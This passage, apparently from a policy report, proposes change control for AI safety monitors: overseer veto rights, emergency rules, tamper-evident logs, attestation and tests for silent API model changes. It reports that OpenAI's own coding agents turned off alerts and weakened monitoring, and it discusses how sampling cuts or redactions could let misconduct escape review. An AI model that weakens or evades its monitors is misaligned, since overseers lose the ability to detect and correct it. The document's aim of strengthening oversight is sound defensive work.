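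Under the nuclear rule, by contrast, an operator assesses each change against its updated safety analysis, which includes the changes it has already made. NEI 96-07, industry guidance endorsed by the NRC, treats an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. In a simplified example with a current dose of 50 units and a limit of 100, the first change can add 5 units, the second 4.5, and so on. After 12 such changes, the dose would be about 86 units, and the operator would have used 72% of its original margin without a licence amendment. Separate guideline values can stop some increases earlier.

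The FDA's approach suits a monitor better than the nuclear one. A moving reference is tolerable in the nuclear case because a fixed limit lies beyond it, but a monitor has no such limit unless the baseline provides one. The developer and the outside overseer could agree on a minimum overall chance of an alert, in addition to the detection floor on the replay set.

A developer could also reset the count by registering a new baseline. Sometimes it will need to, for example after replacing the whole system, but replacing the baseline should count as a major change and the original should stay available for comparison. Hsu and colleagues add a safeguard by giving each claim an expiry date as well as ending it after a material change. This would make the developer justify the whole configuration from time to time, even if no single change had been large enough to require it.

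### Notice, objection and veto

The outside overseer could have one of three rights over a major change. With a right to notice, it learns of the change and can ask questions, but the developer decides. With a right to object, it has a set period, such as ten working days, to raise an objection while the change waits. If it objects, a senior person at the developer has to reply in writing before the change can go ahead. With a veto, it has to agree before the change can go ahead.

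An overseer's veto would prevent the developer from setting the strength of its own scrutiny, but there are also good arguments against it. The overseer does not pay for the computing power, so it has little reason to accept any loosening, even a sensible one. An overseer that has approved a configuration also has a stake in it, and may find it awkward to report a year later that the configuration was too weak.

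One compromise would be to let the overseer object to any major loosening, but veto only changes that take the monitor below the agreed minimum. The overseer would enforce a limit that the developer had accepted in advance, without choosing individual settings. If the minimum chance of an alert is 55%, the overseer can refuse the across-the-board cut, which would lower the chance to 36%. The developer could then propose the targeted plan, which also reads half of all sessions. Because that plan reads 81% of the bad sessions, the chance of an alert would be about 58%. The overseer could not block this plan, but it could still object, particularly because the chance would be only 27% for sessions outside the high-risk group.

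### When a stricter setting weakens the monitor

A change that looks like tightening the monitor can reduce the amount of misconduct that reaches a person. This is a problem for a simpler rule that would let the developer tighten the monitor freely and require consent only for loosening it. Such a rule would reflect the developer's incentives and let engineers respond to a new threat without waiting for permission.

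Suppose ten sessions a day involve serious misconduct. At the current threshold, the monitor raises 50 alerts a day, covering seven of the ten, and reviewers have time to spend ten minutes on each alert. The developer then lowers the threshold, and the monitor raises 300 alerts, covering nine of the ten. If reviewers still open 50 alerts and choose them at random, they will find an average of 1.5 misconduct sessions a day, down from seven. If they open the highest-scoring alerts first, they will find the same seven. If they try to open all 300, they will have 100 seconds for each and will probably dismiss some real cases.

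Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that as AI systems and their monitors scale up, it may become harder to balance sensitivity to incidents against the burden of frequent alerts. Their paper reviews existing frameworks and does not measure how reviewers perform when alerts are frequent, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The rule can still work if the developer classifies a change by its effect on what reaches a human, not by whether the threshold rises or falls. The developer could lower a threshold immediately if the extra alerts stay within the reviewers' registered limits. Beyond those limits, it would have to add reviewers, show that reviewers will open the most serious alerts first, or treat the change as loosening. This also makes it harder for a developer to flood its reviewers with alerts and then cite the flood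 as a reason for a much higher threshold. The overseer would compare the final threshold with the original baseline, not with the flooded system.

A consent rule can also discourage improvement, because engineers may avoid trying a tighter setting if the developer needs permission to undo it. The developer should therefore be able to declare a trial with an end date, such as 30 days at a lower threshold, and return to the earlier setting without consent. If it keeps the new threshold after the trial, later changes should be compared with both that threshold and the baseline.

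### Release, later check and reversal

After approval, the developer might apply the targeted plan to one workload before extending it to the rest. It should keep the transcripts of unread sessions, because without them nobody could find out what the monitor had missed. SP 800-128 also calls for checking after the release that the organization has implemented the change correctly.

A month later, the team compares the results with its prediction. The monitor is now reading less, so a fall in alerts is not evidence of better behaviour. If sessions outside the high-risk group used to produce 40 alerts a week and the monitor now reads 37.5% of those sessions, it should raise about 15. If it raises five, something else has probably changed, such as the kind of work the agents are doing or how the software selects sessions.

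The team should also run the monitor on some of the sessions it skipped. Suppose it skipped 100,000 sessions in a month, and the team draws 2,000 of them at random. If the monitor raises no alerts on those 2,000, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of the skipped sessions, or 150, would have triggered one. The test cannot find misconduct that the monitor misses even when it reads a session.

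Reports from people can fill part of that gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered production incidents in general, and users may find misbehaving agents harder to spot, but the developer should still look for complaints about sessions that the monitor skipped. If a serious incident occurs, records of later modifications and approvals can help investigators determine whether a decision contributed to it.

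Before it releases the change and sees the results, the developer should decide what will trigger a reversal. Triggers could include a serious incident in an unread session, or more than a set number of alerts in the sample of skipped sessions. Restoring the old rate needs no consent. The approval should lapse on its end date, so the monitor goes back to reading everything unless the developer makes a new case for the cut.

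### Emergency changes

SP 800-128 allows an organization to make a change when there is no time to follow its usual procedure, but its review board should examine the change as soon as practicable afterwards.

Nuclear regulation has a stricter test. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a reactor operator may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure.

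The same test would exclude many supposed emergencies at an AI developer. If computing power runs short, for example, the developer can usually pause some of its agents so that the monitor can still read every session. A real emergency might arise if a faulty monitor blocked staff who were trying to contain a cyberattack. A duty manager should then be able to switch off its blocking function at once and keep its alerts running if possible.

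Each emergency change should expire automatically, for example 72 hours after it takes effect. The developer would notify the overseer within 24 hours and complete a full review within a week. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 similarly gives developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, though the law does not apply that deadline to monitor settings.

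An expiry date alone would not stop a developer from repeatedly declaring emergencies. A developer that declared a three-day emergency every week would have a weakened monitor 43% of the time. Any renewal, or a second emergency for the same reason within a few months, should therefore go through the procedure for major changes.

### What embedded evaluators could do by late 2026

A right to object is useful only if the outside overseer knows enough to use it. In late 2026 the most likely candidates for this role were embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer. Some had gained considerable access and the right to publish conclusions the developer might dislike, but the reported terms of their work did not include authority to approve, delay or reverse a change to a monitor's settings.

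METR had unusually broad access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it could require narrowly defined redactions. METR could publicly question those redactions without revealing what they concealed.

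If Anthropic halved the sampling rate on its internal agents, METR could probably find out, ask the engineers for their reasons and publish its opinion. It might not be able to do the same for customers' sessions, because it could not examine the data. Anthropic could make the cut in either case.

Other evaluators had less freedom. NDTV reports that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in this tier while it reviewed part of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the highest tier, which includes METR, have similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's. An overseer in the lowest tier would need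 the developer's approval to publish an objection to a weaker monitor.

Two METR reports from November 5 illustrate what publication rights can achieve. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They could publish that view even though it was uncomfortable for Anthropic. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work behind the reports was separate from the embedded evaluator programme.

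METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. A developer could make a similar argument for redacting a monitor's sampling rates and thresholds, which might help someone evade it. The public could then learn that an overseer had objected to a change without learning what the change was.

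In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that brought evaluators closer to the monitors themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors could receive resources including source code and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. METR was to assess alignment and monitoring separately, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research would receive records of flagged behaviour and interventions, and assess whether existing safeguards could detect a model that worked covertly against its developers. Both projects could help evaluate a proposed change, for example by showing which kinds of misconduct a lower sampling rate would miss.

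The terms left OpenAI in control of much of that evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and would choose which staff the assessors could interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI did agree to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

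Change control needs an overseer for as long as the monitor runs, or at least a rule about who takes over when a project ends. Apollo Research planned to place six people inside OpenAI for only four months, so they would not be there to object if OpenAI later wanted to weaken a monitor.

An overseer with power over settings would also need more independence than one that only writes reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would fund evaluation work by the consulting company Accenture directly, but wanted pooled or government funding in the long term. In a public letter, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with the developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going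 rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Accenture's approval of a change would therefore reassure outsiders less than approval from an evaluator with no such ties, although the ties do not show that Accenture would approve a bad change. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though critics have questioned its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

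These arrangements are also voluntary, as Tom's Guide notes, and a veto that depends on the developer's goodwill may not survive a serious disagreement. A contract or a law could make the veto more durable, and the developer could also build it into its software. Under the dual authorization control in SP 800-53, CM-5(4), two authorized people must approve a change before it takes effect. If one of them worked for the outside overseer, a developer's engineer could still propose a sampling rate of 50%, but could not put it into effect alone through the normal release system.

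## How changes are recorded and the running monitor is checked

After the developer and the outside overseer decide on a change, the developer records it in a log. Outsiders can rely on that log only if the developer cannot secretly rewrite it and the monitor in use matches it. Engineers have well-tested ways to protect a log from rewriting. Checking that the running monitor matches the log is harder, especially for someone who cannot inspect the model's files.

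### What a log entry contains

When a software release goes wrong, engineers want to know which version and configuration ran, who approved it and what changed. A commentary in SC Media argues that companies hired to test AI models should keep a dated record of these details for every test run. An entry in a monitor's log needs to include the same details and predictions that someone can check later.

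The table gives two entries for the same hypothetical change, the targeted cut in sampling that spares high-risk sessions.

| Field | Weak entry | Testable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | "Sampling optimized" | Sessions outside the high-risk group: from 100% to 37.5%. High-risk sessions: still 100% |
| Time | March 2027 | Requested March 1, 2027; approved March 12; in force March 15, 09:00 UTC |
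| Requester | Monitoring team | Lead engineer, monitoring team |
| Approver | Management | Head of security; the outside overseer had ten working days and did not object |
| Reason | Efficiency | Monitoring cost 60% more than its budget in February |
| Evidence | Internal analysis | February cost report; results for both configurations on the replay set |
| Predicted saving | Significant | 45% of monitoring costs by April 15 |
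| Predicted loss of detection | Minimal | Chance of an alert on a session with serious misconduct: from 71% to 58% |
| Alternatives rejected | None | Halving the rate for all sessions, which would lower that chance to 36% |
| Expiry date | Under review | June 15, 2027, when the rate returns to 100% |

The weak entry may be honest, but no result could prove it wrong, because a saving of either 5% or 50% might count as significant.

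The approver field should name the people who actually made the decision, rather than everyone who could have made it. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that an internal safety advisory group may review, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee, its decisions about whether its protections are sufficient. A log entry would show whether either body took part in a given decision.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which designs a ledger for public participation in AI governance, notes that signed entries make people accountable but can also expose them to coercion and loss of privacy. To reduce these risks, the developer could publish job titles and give the names only to the overseer. The same paper calls for strict versioning of everything an entry refers to. An entry that cites results on the replay set, for example, should identify the exact version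 used, because the results are hard to interpret if the developer has since replaced half the cases.

### Comparing predictions with results

A month after the change, the developer adds a second entry with the results. Suppose monitoring costs have fallen by 28% instead of the predicted 45%. The prediction was based on all sessions being about the same length, but the high-risk sessions are four times as long as the others, so the monitor still reads 69% as much as it did before. Monitoring remains 15% over budget. The overseer accepted weaker detection in exchange for a larger saving than the change has produced, which is a good reason to review the approval before June.

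The loss of detection is harder to check because nobody sees the misconduct in sessions that the monitor skips, but it can still be estimated. The developer forecasts that the monitor will miss about 19% of sessions with serious misconduct because it skips them.

Suppose reviewers confirm 26 serious cases in high-risk sessions during the month and 6 in the others. The monitor read 37.5% of the other sessions, so they contained an estimated 16 cases in total. It therefore skipped about 10 of an estimated 42 cases, or 24%, which is somewhat worse than predicted. With only 6 cases to extrapolate from, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 36%. The developer should record that the prediction has not been contradicted so far, and repeat the calculation with three months of data when the approval expires.

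The developer should always add results and corrections as new entries. If it could edit its original predictions, it could make them look accurate whatever happened.

### Making back-dating and deletion visible

A developer that controls its own log could improve a reason after an incident, remove an embarrassing entry or write one in June and date it March. It can make such tampering visible by including in each entry the cryptographic fingerprint of the one before:

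fingerprint of entry *n* = Hash(text of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Hash stands for the standard software that computes the fingerprint. Suppose the log has 40 entries and the developer rewrites entry 12. Its new fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 13, so the developer also has to rewrite entry 13 and every entry after it. Anyone who kept the old fingerprint of entry 40 will notice that it has changed. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes the same construction for models that go on learning after release. Each fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint and the model's current weights (the numbers it learned in training), so an inspector can check the entire history against the latest fingerprint.

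Chaining records in this way takes little computing time. The software library described in *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) needed only tens of microseconds per event. It also flagged every change in 2,000 randomized trials, each of which altered, reordered, inserted or deleted events. As Nakrani points out, this detection follows from the design, so the trials mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

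A chain gives little protection if the developer holds the only copy. The developer could rebuild every entry from number 12 onward, or drop the last three, and the chain would contain no mismatch. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log kept within the operator's systems may provide evidence of tampering, but that outsiders still have to trust the operator.

The developer should therefore send the overseer the latest fingerprint and the number of entries every day, even when nothing has changed. This reveals none of the confidential text and prevents the overseer from mistaking a missing entry for a week without changes.

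An independent timestamp exposes back-dating. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the developer sends a fingerprint of the entry to a timestamping service, which returns a signed token with the date and time. A developer that writes an entry in June can still type "March" at the top, but its earliest token will be from June. With timestamps alone, the developer could still prepare three different justifications in March, have all three stamped, and later produce whichever one suited it. If every stamped entry also has to be added to the chain, the other two would remain visible to the overseer.

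### Certificate Transparency as a working precedent

The internet already relies on logs of this kind. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If an authority issues a certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the website. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue, so that a site's owner can look for any that it never requested. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

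These logs arrange fingerprints in a tree, not a simple chain. The software combines the fingerprints of two entries into one, combines that with the fingerprint of another pair, and continues until a single fingerprint stands for the whole log. The operator signs this top fingerprint. In a log of eight entries, someone who holds one entry needs only three other fingerprints to recompute the top one and confirm that the log includes their entry. This proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. *Right to History* cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes. A second kind of proof confirms that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

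A monitor's change log might gain a few entries a week, so the overseer could read them all. The tree would be more useful for the much larger record of individual reviews, or for letting the public check one entry without seeing the confidential ones around it.

Certificate Transparency also has a weakness. The operator of a log could show different versions to different readers, and each version would look consistent on its own. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies these methods to records of AI agents, explains that Certificate Transparency called for readers to compare the signed top fingerprints they had received but left the means of doing so to later work. Syta and colleagues' solution is to have several independent witnesses sign each version before anyone accepts it. For an AI monitor, the witnesses could be the overseer, a regulator and a university. A developer could not then show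 the regulator a stricter configuration than it had shown the overseer, unless the witnesses helped it.

Browsers do much to enforce logging. Chrome and Safari reject a public website's certificate if it comes without proof of logging, so an authority that skips the log issues certificates its customers cannot use. Deployment software could do the same for monitors by refusing to load any configuration whose fingerprint is not in the log.

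### Unlogged and untrue entries

These methods protect the developer's records from later alteration, but they don't ensure that the records are true or complete. If the developer says it made a change because of a shortage of computing power when it actually wanted fewer alerts, the chain will preserve the false reason. If it changes a setting without recording the change, every fingerprint will still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but not that it receives every event.

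Undisclosed departures from registered plans are a familiar problem in science, but the researcher at least knows about the departure, whereas a developer may not know that its monitor has become weaker. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its own agents had weakened its internal monitoring during coding tasks. Diario TI reports that an outside review that month found that about a tenth of certain OpenAI coding traffic may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Neither finding establishes that OpenAI intended to weaken its monitoring. A log that relied on staff to report each change would probably have missed both cases, because staff cannot report changes they have not noticed.

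Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring* reports that after the first disclosure, OpenAI began developing a stricter rule under which its systems would automatically end tasks that do not meet the required monitoring conditions. The rule would not depend on anyone remembering to write an entry, much as a browser automatically rejects an unlogged certificate. Outsiders would still need to confirm that it works. METR had not evaluated OpenAI's reported repairs when CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* appeared.

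### Comparing the running monitor with the record

The most direct check is to fingerprint the files the monitor has loaded, including the model's weights, the prompt and the settings, and compare the fingerprints with the log. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a similar check for AI agents at financial institutions. Software scans each agent's configuration whenever someone edits it and on a fixed schedule. It collects the model's identifier and version and a fingerprint of the prompt, and an agent without a valid entry in the inventory cannot run. The paper tests its framework only in a simulation with 17 agents, but the scheduled scan would suit a monitor well because it can find changes that bypassed the normal editing process.

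A fingerprint shows that two files differ but not how much the difference matters. Each mismatch therefore needs an explanation, and the developer should run the replay set again if the difference involves anything the monitor uses to reach its judgment.

Matching files do not guarantee that the monitor reads the sessions it should, so the overseer should also compare the numbers of sessions and reviews. Suppose a separate log of computing jobs shows a million eligible sessions in a week, all with a registered sampling rate of 50%. Random sampling should produce about 500,000 reviews and would almost never miss that figure by more than 2,000. If the monitor completed only 490,000 reviews, about 10,000 are missing for a reason other than chance.

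The overseer can check the context limit in a similar way. If sessions average 40,000 tokens and the monitor processes only 12,000 per session it reads, it cannot be reading full histories. Totals can still hide a bias towards short or harmless sessions, so the overseer needs separate counts for each workload and session length range.

Known test cases check the whole path from session to alert. The overseer places recorded or staged misconduct among ordinary sessions and counts the resulting alerts. If the monitor is supposed to read every session and catch 80% of these cases, 50 tests should produce about 40 alerts. If the developer has secretly halved the sampling rate, they will produce about 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But 50 tests are too few to reveal a small cut. Reducing the sampling rate from 100% to 90% would lower the expected number of alerts only from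 40 to 36, and the overseer would need about 170 tests to have a good chance of noticing. The developer must not be able to recognize the tests, or it could monitor them more closely than real sessions.

Checks that run on the developer's computers have a common weakness. If the developer's software reports the fingerprints, someone could alter it to report the registered values whatever monitor was running. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. A protected part of the processor computes the fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the developer cannot extract. Each signed report must include a new random number sent by the overseer, so the developer cannot reuse an old report.

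Attestation can show what one machine has loaded, but the developer might send most sessions somewhere else, so the protected hardware would also have to count the sessions it processed. *Right to History* describes an earlier design by Chun and colleagues, Attested Append-Only Memory, which puts a small unalterable log in the trusted part of a computer system and slows the system by only about 4%. That design was for groups of computers that have to agree with one another even if some are faulty, so the slowdown for a large language model could be quite different. The overseer would also have to trust the company that made the hardware.

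Each review should carry the fingerprint of the configuration that produced it. If the developer discovers in September that a faulty prompt was in use for part of June, it can then list the affected sessions and review them again. The SC Media commentary describes what happens without such a link: logs have expired, the team that ran the tests is not the team that maintains the software, and nobody recorded which jobs adopted a changed configuration. It proposes giving customers the right to ask which of their past test runs used a configuration that later proved defective. An outside overseer could ask for the same right over a monitor's reviews.

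### When another company hosts the model

Some monitors use a model that runs on another company's servers. The developer sends each session through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and receives a score. The developer cannot compute a fingerprint of the model's weights because it never has the weights file. An overseer may have the same problem if the developer lets it query the monitor's model but not inspect it.

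Providers often offer pinned versions, which carry a fixed name and date and are supposed to stay the same. Customers have to trust that they do, and providers have reasons to make changes. They may update their servers, respond to a newly discovered way of misusing the model, or switch to a compressed version to save money.

Some changes are mistakes, such as the infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the cause (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also cites three incidents that year in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. A monitor that depended on either service might have changed without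 its developer logging a change.

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing two answers is not enough to tell whether a model has changed. Most services choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Even without this randomness, the calculations can vary slightly with the chip used and the other requests the server is processing. A checker therefore has to test whether the answers differ by more than their normal variation.

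*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents an inexpensive way to detect changes in a model served through an API. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it might produce, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The test sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and repeats this several times. It then averages the log probability of each possible token and compares the averages with those from an earlier set of requests. To judge whether the difference is more than noise, the software repeatedly shuffles the old and new results together, splits them at random, and counts how often the split produces a difference at least as large.

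The researchers tried the method on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered copies of each, some with extensive changes and some with a single step of extra training. In the table, a score of 1 means a method always ranks an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for a year of hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

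| Method | What it sends | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of full answers | 25 prompts, each with a 50-token answer | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so the advantage in cost is much clearer than the advantage in accuracy. All three methods had difficulty with LoRA fine-tuning, a common technique that retrains a model by adding a small set of new parameters.

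The same researchers then checked 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach particular models, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The detections were statistical, and the method does not distinguish a new model from a change of server hardware. If that rate is typical, operators of a monitor on a hosted model should expect about one such change a year, often enough that the log should include them.

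Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return log probabilities. The 2026 paper avoids this requirement by looking for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie. If *d* is the difference between the raw scores that the model gives the two tokens and *T* is the temperature, the first token appears with probability

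1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

When two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share rises to only 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%. But when a prompt has one clear favourite, a model at low temperature keeps giving the same answer after a small change in the scores.

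To find the ties, the software sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services that Chauvin and colleagues tested. They tested the method on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and report that it costs about one-thirtieth as much as comparable methods that also use only the text of the answers.

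Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. A test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time would raise about 438 false alarms a year if run hourly. At an error rate of one in 100,000, a false alarm would come about once in 11 years, but the test would miss more of the subtle changes. A sensible compromise is to run a small test often and confirm any alarm with a larger one.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider might also detect unusual queries and send only those to the model it claims to offer. A stream of requests containing the single letter "x" would be easy to spot. The paper therefore requires a test to resist such evasion, as well as to be accurate and use few queries. Its test compares a service with a trusted copy of an open model. An overseer that held a certified copy of the monitor's model could use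 the same approach, with ordinary monitoring sessions as the test questions. Some customers reach a model through a relay, an intermediary that is supposed to pass on their requests but could serve a different model instead. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a low-cost test for that case.

Identity tests can show that a model has changed but can't show whether it has become a worse monitor. After a confirmed alarm, the developer should log an external change with the date of detection, ask the provider for an explanation and run the replay set again. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, note that changes in a deployed model can make earlier test evidence unrepresentative. They drew 43 audit requirements from 74 publications, asked 128 practitioners about them, and added one on external components and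 suppliers in response to the comments. For a monitor, this means the detection floor still applies when another company caused the change, and the developer should log whatever it does to get back above the floor.

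## What trial registries show about frozen plans

A tamper-evident log can preserve every change to a monitor's configuration, but publishing a baseline may not make the developer more reluctant to depart from it. Nobody has tried the full scheme on an AI monitor, so the best evidence comes from science. Medical researchers have published dated study plans for more than 20 years, and other researchers have counted how often the finished studies depart from them.

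### How registration works

A clinical trial usually measures several things, such as heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. The primary outcome is the one the researchers will use to judge whether the treatment works. If they could choose it after seeing the results, a useless drug would often look effective. With ten independent measures and a 5% risk of a false positive on each, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%.

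To rule out that choice, researchers enter the primary outcome in a public registry before the first patient enrols. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, opened in 2000. In 2005 an international committee of medical editors made advance registration a condition of publication. Thousands of journals now claim to follow that policy, according to the systematic review *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). Researchers can amend an entry at any time, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions, so anyone can look up what the primary outcome was on a given date. Psychologists have adopted a similar practice, called preregistration.

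### Whether registration changed behaviour

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

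Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the primary one, nearly half of the trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate.

The comparison still does not prove that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Every later trial had registered and no earlier trial had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show added benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could argue against some other explanations. For example, the share of trials using a placebo barely changed, so tougher comparison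 treatments were probably not responsible.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, some as early as 1991. The registry is very unlikely to have shaped their original plans, although it may have limited what the researchers could claim once the trials ended.

Comparing registered and unregistered studies from the same period would avoid much of this problem. *Preregistration in practice* describes two such comparisons in psychology. In one, 64% of preregistered studies reported positive results, compared with 79% of the others. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. The paper's own comparison, however, did not find a lower share of positive results among preregistered studies. Researchers also choose whether to preregister, and those who do may differ in other ways. Registration may well restrain researchers, but these studies cannot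 establish by how much.

### Departures from registered plans

Registration has not stopped researchers from changing their plans. The systematic review of 89 articles estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy between the planned and published primary outcomes. Most of the articles did not report whether researchers had disclosed the discrepancies, so the estimate includes some openly declared changes.

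In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) read the amendment histories of 1,746 randomized trials that German university medical centres had completed between 2009 and 2017. In 23% of the trials, the registered primary outcome changed after the trial had started. In 8% of the trials, the change was major, meaning that researchers added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one.

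The team then compared a random sample of 292 trials with the published articles. The primary outcome had changed in some way in 161 trials (55%), and only 2 of those 161 articles mentioned it. Many of the changes were minor, such as a more precise description of a measurement. In 41 trials the article matched the latest registry entry, so the change was visible only in the older versions. Similarly, an AI developer's running monitor could match its current registered configuration even after a long series of changes had loosened it, so an outside overseer needs the whole history.

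The number of amendments is a poor measure of honesty, because an organization that never updates its record will appear never to have changed its plan. Industry-sponsored trials changed their registry entries more often than other trials did (47% against 14%), and Holst and colleagues suggest that this could reflect better reporting by companies.

Preregistration in psychology had similar problems in its early years. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all 23 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. These articles had 38 plans. The team set aside four because it could not tell which document was the final version, and seven because they lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The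 other 24 had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

The team asked the researchers to explain the departures. Some said that journal reviewers had suggested the changes, or that the plan contained a mistake. Others had considered the detail too trivial to report. Claesen and colleagues stress that a departure is not evidence that a researcher manipulated the results. The team also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so departures from those plans were less likely to be counted. The sample is small and comes from one journal when preregistration was new, but a later study, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), also found inconsistencies in statistical models and exclusion rules.

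### Whether anyone compared the plan with the result

A public plan has little effect if nobody checks it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change outcomes if they declare and explain the change. The team therefore counted a declared change as correct reporting.

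Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that these were new.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Average delay |
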